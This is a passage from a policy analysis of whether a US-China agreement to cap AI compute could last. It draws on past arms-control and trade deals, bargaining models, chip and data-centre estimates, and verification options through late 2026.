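In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy capped the total tonnage of their battleships. Japan wanted 70% of the American total. American codebreakers read a telegram in which Tokyo allowed its delegates to accept 60%, so the American delegation held out for 60% and got it. Here the United States could see what a concession was worth to Japan, and it used that knowledge to get better terms.

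Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio. When a second treaty extended the limits to smaller warships in 1930, a nationalist shot the prime minister who had pushed it through. In December 1934 Japan gave two years' notice that it would withdraw, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Japan's withdrawal fits the idea that harsh opening terms shorten a peace, but the Depression and the army's growing power would have strained a fairer treaty too. The United States, Britain and France agreed on new limits, which they could exceed if a country outside the agreement did. In 1938 Japan refused to say how large its new battleships were, and the three governments took the refusal as grounds to build bigger battleships of their own.

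R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that the naval treaty merely reorganised the competition in favour of the country willing to leave. Coe and Vaynman point out that the great powers spent less on large warships for over a decade. Both are partly right, since the navies did turn to building cruisers. But for years Congress did not fund enough ships to reach the treaty limits, so the treaty was not the main reason the United States was unprepared.

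The **INF Treaty** banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them, of which 1,846 were Soviet. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and accused the United States of breaching the treaty. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, and nothing has replaced it.

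Russia had been open about the treaty's growing burden. Its officials had complained for years that neighbours such as China could build missiles that the treaty barred Russia from building. The treaty allowed either side to withdraw but had no procedure for partial relief.

The American response was slow. With the payoffs used earlier for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a five-year delay deters cheating only if δ is at least 0.87. The delay did limited damage because neither side could win a war with a few extra missiles, but a five-year delay after an AI breakout would probably leave no agreement to enforce.

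In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze the reactors that could supply it with plutonium for bombs. The United States promised to provide 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year and to arrange the construction of two modern power reactors, with a target date of 2003. Less than three weeks later, the Republicans won control of Congress, and many of them disliked the deal. Oil shipments often arrived late. Builders did not pour the first concrete for the new reactors until August 2002.

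North Korea could see the delays but not the reason for them. The Clinton administration might have been doing all that Congress would allow, or it might have been stalling, since some American officials expected the North Korean government to collapse before the reactors were due. North Korea had secretly begun work on enriching uranium, a second route to a bomb. Whether it did this in response to the delays or had always intended to is still disputed.

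The United States confronted North Korea about the uranium in October 2002, and oil shipments stopped within weeks. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, restarted its reactor early the next year and tested a bomb in 2006. It shut the reactor down again in 2007 in exchange for oil, but talks then failed over how inspectors would check its declarations, and it tested another bomb in 2009.

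Quick punishment worked no better here than slow punishment did in the INF case. The oil was the main American concession, and stopping it removed North Korea's main reason to keep its plutonium frozen. The two governments might have done better if the penalty for the uranium work had left the plutonium freeze in place. Negotiators of a compute agreement could likewise separate its parts, so that a dispute over one data centre does not end inspections at all the others.

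In the Phase One trade deal of January 2020, China promised to buy at least $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years than it would have at the 2017 rate. The pandemic began almost immediately afterward. China bought about 57% of the promised total and, according to the economist Chad Bown, none of the extra $200 billion.

This case is the closest of the four to Yared's model. Trade statistics showed the shortfall every month, but not how much of it China could have avoided. The pandemic was a good excuse in early 2020 but a weaker one in 2021, when China's total imports rose by about 30%. The shortfall in aircraft was also hard to judge. Chinese airlines had a reason not to buy Boeing's best-selling model, which had been grounded after two crashes, but China's own regulator decided when it could fly there again.

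The agreement required both governments to consult if a natural disaster or other unforeseeable event caused a delay. It also let the injured side impose a proportionate penalty. Neither Trump's first administration nor Biden's imposed one for the missed purchases, although most of the older tariffs stayed in place. In October 2025, Trump's second administration opened an investigation into China's compliance. A new government can also revive an old grievance, the opposite of the forgetting that Yared considers.

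Yared's theory recommends demanding more after each missed concession. No party to the four agreements did this, so the agreements can't show whether it would work.

### The US-China record up to December 2026

The two governments ended their latest trade war with a truce in October 2025. It was due to expire in November 2026, but they extended it by two months at the Washington summit in September. According to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was on course to buy the 25 million tons of soybeans it had promised but was behind on $17 billion of other farm goods. American officials also complained about deliveries of rare earths, metals that electronics manufacturers need. China had again delivered part of what it promised, and the United States responded with a short extension rather than new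 tariffs. The extension resembles probation, though Bessent said only that it gave both sides more time.

The truce now runs until 10 January 2027. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* quotes an analyst who thinks President Trump has less room to deliver on his promises since the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. If he fails to deliver, Beijing will have to judge whether he was unable or unwilling to, as North Korea had to after the 1994 US elections.

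The two countries are also building more routine contacts. A joint Board of Trade began work in September, and Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) reports that the board's farm group first met on 23 and 24 November. Military officials held talks in Washington and Shanghai that month about avoiding crises and unsafe encounters. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) adds that a memorandum on preventing accidents has moved slowly because American officials disagree about it.

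On AI, the September summit produced a regular dialogue about risks and benefits and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the two sides did not make clear which incidents would count or what each would have to report. (The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence".) Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first session in September, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, which gives 27 November as the date of the next. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described that session as upcoming. Whether it took place is unconfirmed.

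Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which draws on conversations with people close to the Chinese side, described the agenda for the November AI dialogue. It included a shared definition of a major risk and rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if a government fails to report one. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report incidents to it. A compute agreement would raise similar problems on a larger scale. A few years of honest incident reports would give each side some evidence about the other before the stakes rose.

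Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says only that AI should always remain under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* recalls that Xi and President Biden had already agreed in 2024 to keep decisions about nuclear weapons under human control.

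TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the Shenzhen understanding. Neither has defined a major operation, or said whether a commander must approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would start.

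None of these arrangements limits compute. The truce covers trade, the dialogue and the channel are for exchanging information, and the Shenzhen understanding concerns who makes military decisions. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips without China's agreement, and it tightened those controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Chris McGuire, a former American security official quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

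### Would China comply?

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank sceptical of arms control, published *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), which argues that Beijing favours limits on AI because it intends to cheat. According to the paper, American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not have to. The paper also argues that China would gain if everyone else slowed down, because it is behind in models and chips. It concludes that the United States should deny China the technology and move as fast as it can.

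The two reasons work against each other. If China gains a great deal from American restraint, it has a reason to comply for as long as it remains behind and expects cheating to be detected, because the United States would then resume the race. The danger of cheating grows as China catches up, which is also when Gan's response window is shortest.

American law is a less reliable guarantee than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. Courts can stop a company from breaking a treaty, but they did not make Congress pay for North Korea's oil on time. A president can also withdraw from an agreement, as Trump did with the INF Treaty. Chinese officials, too, have reasons to doubt that the United States would keep a long-term promise.

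*Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg 2025) argues that the United States and its rivals have nothing to agree on, because the United States wants to preserve the international order and its rivals want to overturn it. But in Coe and Vaynman's model, rivals with opposed interests can still reach deals that both would keep. With good enough monitoring, neither has to trust the other's intentions. The United States and the Soviet Union shared few aims when they signed arms control agreements in 1972 and 1987.

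Whether an agreement holds then depends on whether monitoring can be good enough. R Street says that a lawful AI programme looks the same as an unlawful one and that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, because nobody can measure a model's ability by counting its parameters. It supports continued talks and a crisis hotline but opposes any binding limit.

Chips and training operations are closer equivalents of tonnage than parameters are. Tonnage was also an imperfect measure, since it did not capture a ship's speed or the quality of its guns, and the treaties had to limit gun sizes separately. But R Street is right that the measure would be less stable for AI. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues assume, a training run of a fixed size can achieve what would have taken 27 times as many operations three years earlier, a much faster improvement than battleships of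 a fixed tonnage saw in the 1920s.

R Street blames the failure of both the naval treaties and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 on poor verification and the low penalty for leaving. Poor verification explains the convention's failure, because it had no inspections and the Soviet Union built a huge secret weapons programme while belonging to it. But it doesn't explain the failure of the naval treaties, because states could count each other's battleships and Japan announced its departure two years in advance. The two cases suggest that a compute agreement needs inspectors and that each side should prepare for the other to leave.

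A third sceptical argument, which is harder to answer, is that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement itself (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026). The slow response to Russia's missile and the lack of a penalty for China's purchases both fit this description. Dodge and Hochberg add that the Allies knew about Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and let them continue. According to Coe and Vaynman, the inspections in Germany had worked while they lasted, so the problem was the Allies' unwillingness to act on what they knew, which better sensors would not fix. An agreement could set small penalties in advance, so that leaders would not have to choose between ignoring a breach and ending the deal.

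China's record of keeping agreements is mixed, but it consists mostly of promises to buy goods. The United States could easily observe those purchases, and they had little effect on Chinese security, so the record is weak evidence about what China would do with a secret data centre.

### Why surviving treaties are a biased sample

Historians can study compliance only with agreements that states signed. If Coe and Vaynman are right, states sign mainly where monitoring is easy or harmless, so past compliance overstates how well states would comply where monitoring is neither.

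Suppose rival states consider 1,000 possible deals. Half are easy to monitor, and states would keep 90% of those they signed. The other half are hard to monitor, and states would keep only 30%. If states sign 80% of the easy deals and 5% of the hard ones, they sign 425 deals and keep about 86% of them. That 86% greatly overstates the 30% chance that a deal that is hard to monitor would hold. It is still unclear which group a compute agreement belongs to. A cap on large data centres looks fairly easy to monitor, but a limit on what researchers do inside them looks hard.

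Some treaties may have lasted for decades because they required little of their members or faced no serious crisis. Their survival does not show that governments were patient, or that they would have forgiven a partner in real difficulty. Some apparent successes may also be undetected failures. Western governments had little idea of the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme until a scientist defected in 1989, and anyone studying compliance before then could have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success.

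The sceptics' examples have the opposite bias, because sceptics pick treaties that ended badly. How a treaty ended is weak evidence of what would have happened without it. North Korea built a bomb, but it had been constructing two larger reactors when it signed the Agreed Framework, and it never finished either. In Yared's model, even the best possible deal can break down without anyone cheating, so a breakdown alone doesn't prove that the states should never have signed.

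## What is known of American and Chinese patience and costs

Whether a compute deal would last depends on what the American and Chinese governments value now. Analysts can measure some relevant facts, such as the size of a data centre, and infer others from how each government behaves. Only each government knows what it would give up to avoid a race, and it has reasons to mislead its rival about this.

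### How far ahead each government looks

A leader's time in office is the easiest part of patience to observe. President Trump cannot run again, so a new American president will take office in January 2029, the year the two countries strike their deal in Plan A. Xi Jinping has led China since 2012 and faces no term limit. This suggests a lower q for Xi in the earlier formula, where a leader gives next year a weight of δ(1−q). But outsiders don't know how long Xi will stay or who would succeed him.

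American policy on chips has also changed quickly. In January 2025, the Biden administration published its AI Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide limits on chip exports. The next administration never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Chinese officials therefore have reason to fear that an American promise about chips would be just as short-lived.

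China looks more patient in its chip policy. It has spent years building an industry that still cannot match Nvidia, accepting a cost now for independence later. But a government can be patient about industry and still doubt that a treaty would last long enough to be worth keeping. In Fearon's model, a more patient Beijing would also hold out longer for good terms.

Even a patient government will hardly be deterred by a penalty three years away if it thinks AI may decide the contest next year. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining, the first stage of building a model, as soon as 2027. METR, which evaluates AI systems, has studied how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the summary in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*,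 capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own research work probably explains most of the increase.

Naam replies in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is messier than benchmarks. Inside OpenAI, the length of tasks AI could finish with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than well-known forecasts implied. This is a reason to doubt the shortest timelines, although growth slower than forecast can still be very fast.

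Governments have said little about which of these views they hold. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a belief among strategists that the first country to reach human-level general AI will found a "hundred-year dynasty". Its account of Chinese strategy is based on imagining what a Chinese planner would do, so it is weak evidence of what Xi believes. *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) predicts that most breakthroughs will spread quickly to rivals, leaving only a brief advantage. A government that accepted this prediction would see less to gain from a breakout.

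When asked whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, Vice President JD Vance said he did not know, partly because China might not pause (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*). A government that preferred joint restraint could give this answer sincerely, but it would also be convenient for one that meant to race.

### What a limit would cost each side

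The United States has far more compute to give up than China. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimates the ratio at about seven to one, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, at nine to one. If both countries were capped at China's present total, the United States would lose 86 to 89% of its compute and China would lose nothing. A cap at the American total would stop American growth at once but let China keep expanding for years.

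Planned investment raises the American cost further. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a project to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. Investors and builders would lobby against a treaty that left such sites half empty. Company announcements show how much money is at stake, but only the White House could judge how much overriding the investors and builders would hurt a president politically.

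The loss of strategic advantage may be smaller than the loss of investment. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. If American developers slow down, Chinese ones have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American compute would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

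Parrack also thinks the United States can slow down because it would keep its advantage in compute. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies keep theirs separate. If the United States has nine times as much compute as China and five American companies share it equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project that used every chip in China.

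These arguments imply that the United States would lose less by conceding, but also that it has less reason to seek a deal. ChinaTalk uses its estimate to argue for regulating without a deal.

Under a cap, China would mainly lose future growth. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the country's largest AI data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to identify the cooling units on each building for Epoch AI. From the heat those units could remove, they estimated that the computers in four buildings could draw 286 megawatts. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports two cross-checks: the site's substation can supply 304 megawatts and its backup generators 230.

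Cottier and Bye estimated the number of chips from the site's power, using Huawei's estimated sales and assuming that a chip goes into service four months after its sale. Horinger's three operating buildings would then hold about 113,000 chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The estimate for Horinger ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so even if the figure for Colossus 2 were exact, the percentage could be anywhere from 3 to 12%.

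The 7% figure compares two sites, and the gap between the countries is narrower. CSIS argued that a country's largest concentration of chips matters more than its total. It said China could match training clusters of 100,000 chips and perhaps keep up as American clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000. Horinger has passed 100,000 chips, but its chips are weaker, and the largest American site has grown to the equivalent of more than a million H100s. China could still combine several sites for one training run, and CSIS says it reportedly already does.

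Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's cost so far at $6.4 billion and projects that it will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, at a total cost of $13.3 billion. Plan A's limit of one doubling a year would allow the site about 190,000 by then, so the limit would do little to slow China there for now.

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip, and electricity is not holding China back. Epoch AI expects the gap in usable memory to narrow from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while Nvidia's lead in computing speed per unit of memory roughly triples. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

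All these figures cover only chips that analysts know about. CSIS suggests that China could hide the power use of large clusters in places such as aluminium smelters, and that Washington might learn of a major advance one or two years late. Only Beijing knows whether it has such sites, how much its military plans depend on them, and how much it values catching up.

### What each side would lose in a breakdown

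A restriction adds to the breakdown loss only if the deal would lift it and a collapse would bring it back. This condition matters for the rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released in mid-November 2026. Chinese companies that could not import advanced chips had been renting them in other countries, and BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop this.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that gives companies with Chinese headquarters or parents more than a set amount of computing power, about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit also applies across linked data centres and to chips already in place. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with an exception for some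 American companies. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Operators that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, a period that ends after the current trade truce does.

The lost access seems to be hurting Chinese developers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu has delayed releases for lack of chips, while data centres elsewhere in Asia have spare capacity. It puts the Chinese lag at three to six months and suggests it could grow to nine, partly because of American companies' defences against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. These reports are early, and one index that shows a wider gap has recently changed its tests.

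If a compute agreement left the rule in place, China would suffer these losses whether or not the agreement survived, so they would not deter it from cheating. If the agreement gave China licensed access, a breakdown would end that access, and the prospect of losing it would help deter cheating.

The United States depends on China for rare earths and, increasingly, for cheap AI. Chinese developers release many open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) reports that in August 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that directs work to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much to use. OpenRouter covers only part of the market, and its records exclude models that companies run themselves. If an agreement broke down, American companies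 would still have the models they had already downloaded, so the immediate loss would be small compared with a cut in rare earths.

Fear of uncontrolled AI could outweigh all of this. Pachocki expects the main methods of checking models for dangerous behaviour to keep getting worse as models improve, and proposes that developers agree on limits they will not cross until they have better methods. This is evidence of concern inside a leading company. Both governments have acknowledged that AI is risky, but such statements are easy to make, and nobody has measured how bad either government thinks an open race would be.

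### Do export controls create leverage or destroy it?

If China needs American chips, the United States can offer them in return for restraint. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* opposes looser controls and warns that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. That estimate also shows how much the United States has to offer. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that Chinese developers prefer Western chips because the software for domestic ones is unreliable and poorly documented.

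The opposing argument is that controls lead China to learn to do without American chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones. DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's system to Huawei's, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese regulators have also told new data centres that receive state funding to use only domestic chips, according to a Reuters report cited in Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. In Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, a Huawei executive claims that Chinese chip companies have largely overcome the American curbs, but Huawei has an interest in saying so, and the estimates for Horinger and for Huawei's output contradict the claim.

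China began building its chip industry years before the AI boom, as Hugging Face notes, so lifting the controls would probably not end the effort. But tighter controls make the effort more urgent and give Chinese chip makers a protected market. Both sides of the dispute may be right, over different periods. The controls give Washington a lot to trade now, and that advantage will shrink if Huawei's memory supply improves as Epoch AI expects. It may not disappear by 2030, because Nvidia's chips are improving too.

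Beijing's order to its data centres is also a clue about its patience. A government that gives up better chips today seems to value later independence highly. But Beijing may instead fear that foreign chips contain hidden controls, or simply want to protect Huawei.

The form of the offer matters as much as its size. The United States cannot easily take back H200s once it has shipped them, so China could cheat after delivery. The owner of rented compute, however, can switch it off. Under the new rule, Washington could license access while China kept to a cap and withdraw the licence after a breach. In Stafford and Trager's model, a follower that only rents is less able to punish a leader that breaks its word, so China would probably also want some hardware of its own.

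Self-sufficiency would also make monitoring harder. Today inspectors could count most advanced chips at a few plants outside China. If China made its own chips, memory and machinery, inspectors would have to rely on counts from the government they were inspecting.

### What inspectors could see and what they would give away

Governments could combine three methods of monitoring.

| Method | What it can observe | What it could reveal to a rival | Cost | Maturity |
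|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Production, sales and the size of known sites | The size of a country's stock and the weak points in its supply | Low, since private analysts already do it | In use, with wide margins of error |
| Data-centre audits | Chips on site, how they connect, and usage records | Military work, training methods, and how fast a state could mobilise its compute | Staff time plus lost secrets, which nobody has priced | Inspectors could count chips now, but methods for protecting secrets are unproven |
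| Hardware guarantees | Whether a computation obeys an agreed rule | Little, if the design works | Under $10 billion at first, by Plan A's estimate | Parts exist, but no complete system does |

If a treaty capped each site at 100,000 H100-equivalents, the satellite estimate for Horinger would not show whether Huawei was complying, because 100,000 is well within the estimate's range of uncertainty. Outsiders also cannot see what the chips are being used for. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses its compute unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

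The November rule moves in that direction by requiring exporters to keep records of how foreign data centres check who owns their customers. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia will make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. An agreement could build on such records, but the American threshold is far too high for MIRI's draft treaty. A customer with 750 H100s would need just over two weeks to complete a training run of 10^24 operations, the size at which the draft's ban begins.

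Audits inside data centres could reveal more, but Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that a computation leaves no physical trace. A nuclear inspector can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but an AI inspector would have to rely on logs. A cheater might forge them, and they could reveal a great deal about an honest operator.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies Coe and Vaynman's argument about intrusive inspections to AI and adds a feedback loop through which technically better monitoring can leave less room for a deal. Better analysis helps a monitor catch cheating, but it also lets the monitor extract more secrets from the same data. A series of simple compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are, and a rival could store the reports until it had better tools for analysing them. The inspected state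 therefore restricts access, which increases doubts about compliance and leads opponents at home to demand more intrusive checks.

Technical measurements cannot determine how much doubt about compliance is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven, but neither number was based on seismology. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that required inspectors.

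Hardware guarantees such as the chips Aarne and Petrie propose would avoid some of this, because a chip that blocks forbidden computations need not report what it is doing. In the design that Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse describe, the chip disables itself if it detects tampering, and a group of states would have to approve any change to the rules. Manufacturers have protected other sensitive chips with tamper-resistant enclosures for more than 20 years, but no one has shown that these enclosures would stop a government that owned the chips and had years to work on them. Cryptographic proofs can confirm that a computation followed a rule while revealing nothing else, but in 2025 they took too much computing power for all but narrow uses. Daley cites newer work that reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but it falls well short of a system that could withstand a hostile state.

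Existing chips lack such processors too, so states would have to modify or replace millions of them or monitor them in other ways. Daley recommends joint tests before states settle their treaty positions. The scientists who prepared the verification system for the later comprehensive test ban spent two decades on their joint tests, and AI negotiators would need results much sooner.

### Whether compute stays worth limiting

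A cap on compute restrains AI only as long as developers cannot get the same results from fewer chips. The data Pachocki published in November 2026 are relevant to how long that will last. They give the log-perplexity of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so a lower score is better.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by METR, fitted two straight lines to the data, with a break in February 2026. The score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a score of about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the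 old rate and less than five months at the new one.

Companies can lower the score with more compute as well as with better methods, so a sevenfold faster fall in the score does not mean that efficiency is improving seven times as fast. The difference matters for a treaty because a compute cap would have prevented the progress that came from more compute, while much of the progress that came from better methods would have happened anyway.

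Pachocki mostly credits long-term investments in research and compute, and credits automation only to a small extent. The forum post *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and unused compute at once. If so, the fast trend is a one-time catch-up. A METR employee quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* thinks efficiency gains are a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. The same post reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the break may be an artefact of measurement.

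Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indices of AI capability have stayed on trend and do not show the same break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use long outputs, which a score for predicting text does not measure. One company's data over less than a year therefore cannot establish how fast a cap would become less effective.

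The catch-up reading would still be a problem for a pause. If companies may keep doing research but may not train large models, they will accumulate untested improvements, and the first to break the pause can apply them all at once. Forethought's worry about unused compute would then also apply to unused ideas, which inspectors cannot count.

Data covering a longer period show slower improvement. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the published training methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. In small training runs, better data made compute 12 times as effective, and better models made it 3.7 times as effective. If those gains multiply, compute became about 44 times as effective in six years, or 1.9 times a year. Scher and colleagues assume a factor of three, but even at the slower rate, negotiators would have to cut the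 permitted size of a training run to about a seventh over three years to hold capability constant. Patel and Han tested only small runs and public methods, so the leading companies may have done better.

The unit in which a treaty measures compute can also become outdated. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports an Epoch AI estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while peak computing speed grew only 2.6-fold. Newer chips have more and faster memory, which helps when running an AI model with a long history of work. A cap in H100-equivalents is based on peak speed, so a country could stay under it while replacing old chips with new ones and running many more agents. The agent estimate relies on a model of the hardware, and in one test a leading chip achieved only about half the predicted performance.

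AI's growing role in research is more favourable to compute limits. If AI agents discover better methods, they will need chips to run and to carry out experiments, so a cap on a country's total compute would slow algorithmic progress too. A limit on only the size of single training runs would not, because a company could devote all its remaining chips to research. Algorithmic progress is therefore a stronger argument against limiting only the size of runs than against limiting total compute.

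Pachocki proposes limits based partly on perplexity, which would track a model's quality more directly than compute does. But different companies use different datasets, and perplexity does not measure reasoning and other abilities that developers add after pretraining. OpenAI's perplexity score barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model could do far more. Each rival government would also have to let the other test its best models, and trust that the other had not hidden a better one. Chips are much harder to hide, though they are a less precise measure of danger.

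### Which way the evidence moves the conditions

None of this evidence supplies a number for δ, L or X, but most of it has a direction.

| Evidence | Basis | Effect on a deal |
|---|---|---|
| American leaders and chip rules change often | Observed | Lowers the effective δ of an American leader and gives China less future benefit to expect |
| AI may soon speed up its own development | Measured in part, disputed | Shortens the response window and makes late penalties weaker |
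| Breakthroughs spread quickly to rivals | Inferred | Lowers the gain from a breakout |
| China relies on following American work | Inferred | Lengthens the window in Gan's model if the leader stops |
| The United States has seven to nine times China's compute | Estimated | Raises the American cost of conceding under an equal cap |
| China lacks advanced chips | Estimated | Lowers the Chinese cost of accepting a cap, for now |
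| Washington has restricted remote access | Observed | Raises China's breakdown loss only if a deal would restore the access |
| China is building its own chip industry | Observed | Lowers China's breakdown loss and makes chips harder to count |
| Inspections can leak secrets | Inferred | Raises the cost of monitoring and so lowers the amount both sides will accept in Gan's model |
| Algorithms are improving | Measured, at an uncertain rate | Forces negotiators to tighten a cap repeatedly, with a new hidden cost each time |
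| Leaders fear uncontrolled AI | Known only to each government | Raises the breakdown loss, though extreme fear can make a threat to race unbelievable |

Time matters most when China is the conceding state. Yared's condition for lasting restraint, that δL exceed X, is easier for China to meet while it has few chips to give up (a small X) and would gain a lot from licensed access to American ones (a large L). As Huawei's output grows, X rises and L falls. In Yared's model, a larger X can lengthen the first peace, but a smaller L does not. So if the American government waits for its controls to improve its bargaining position, China may meanwhile become better able to do without a deal.
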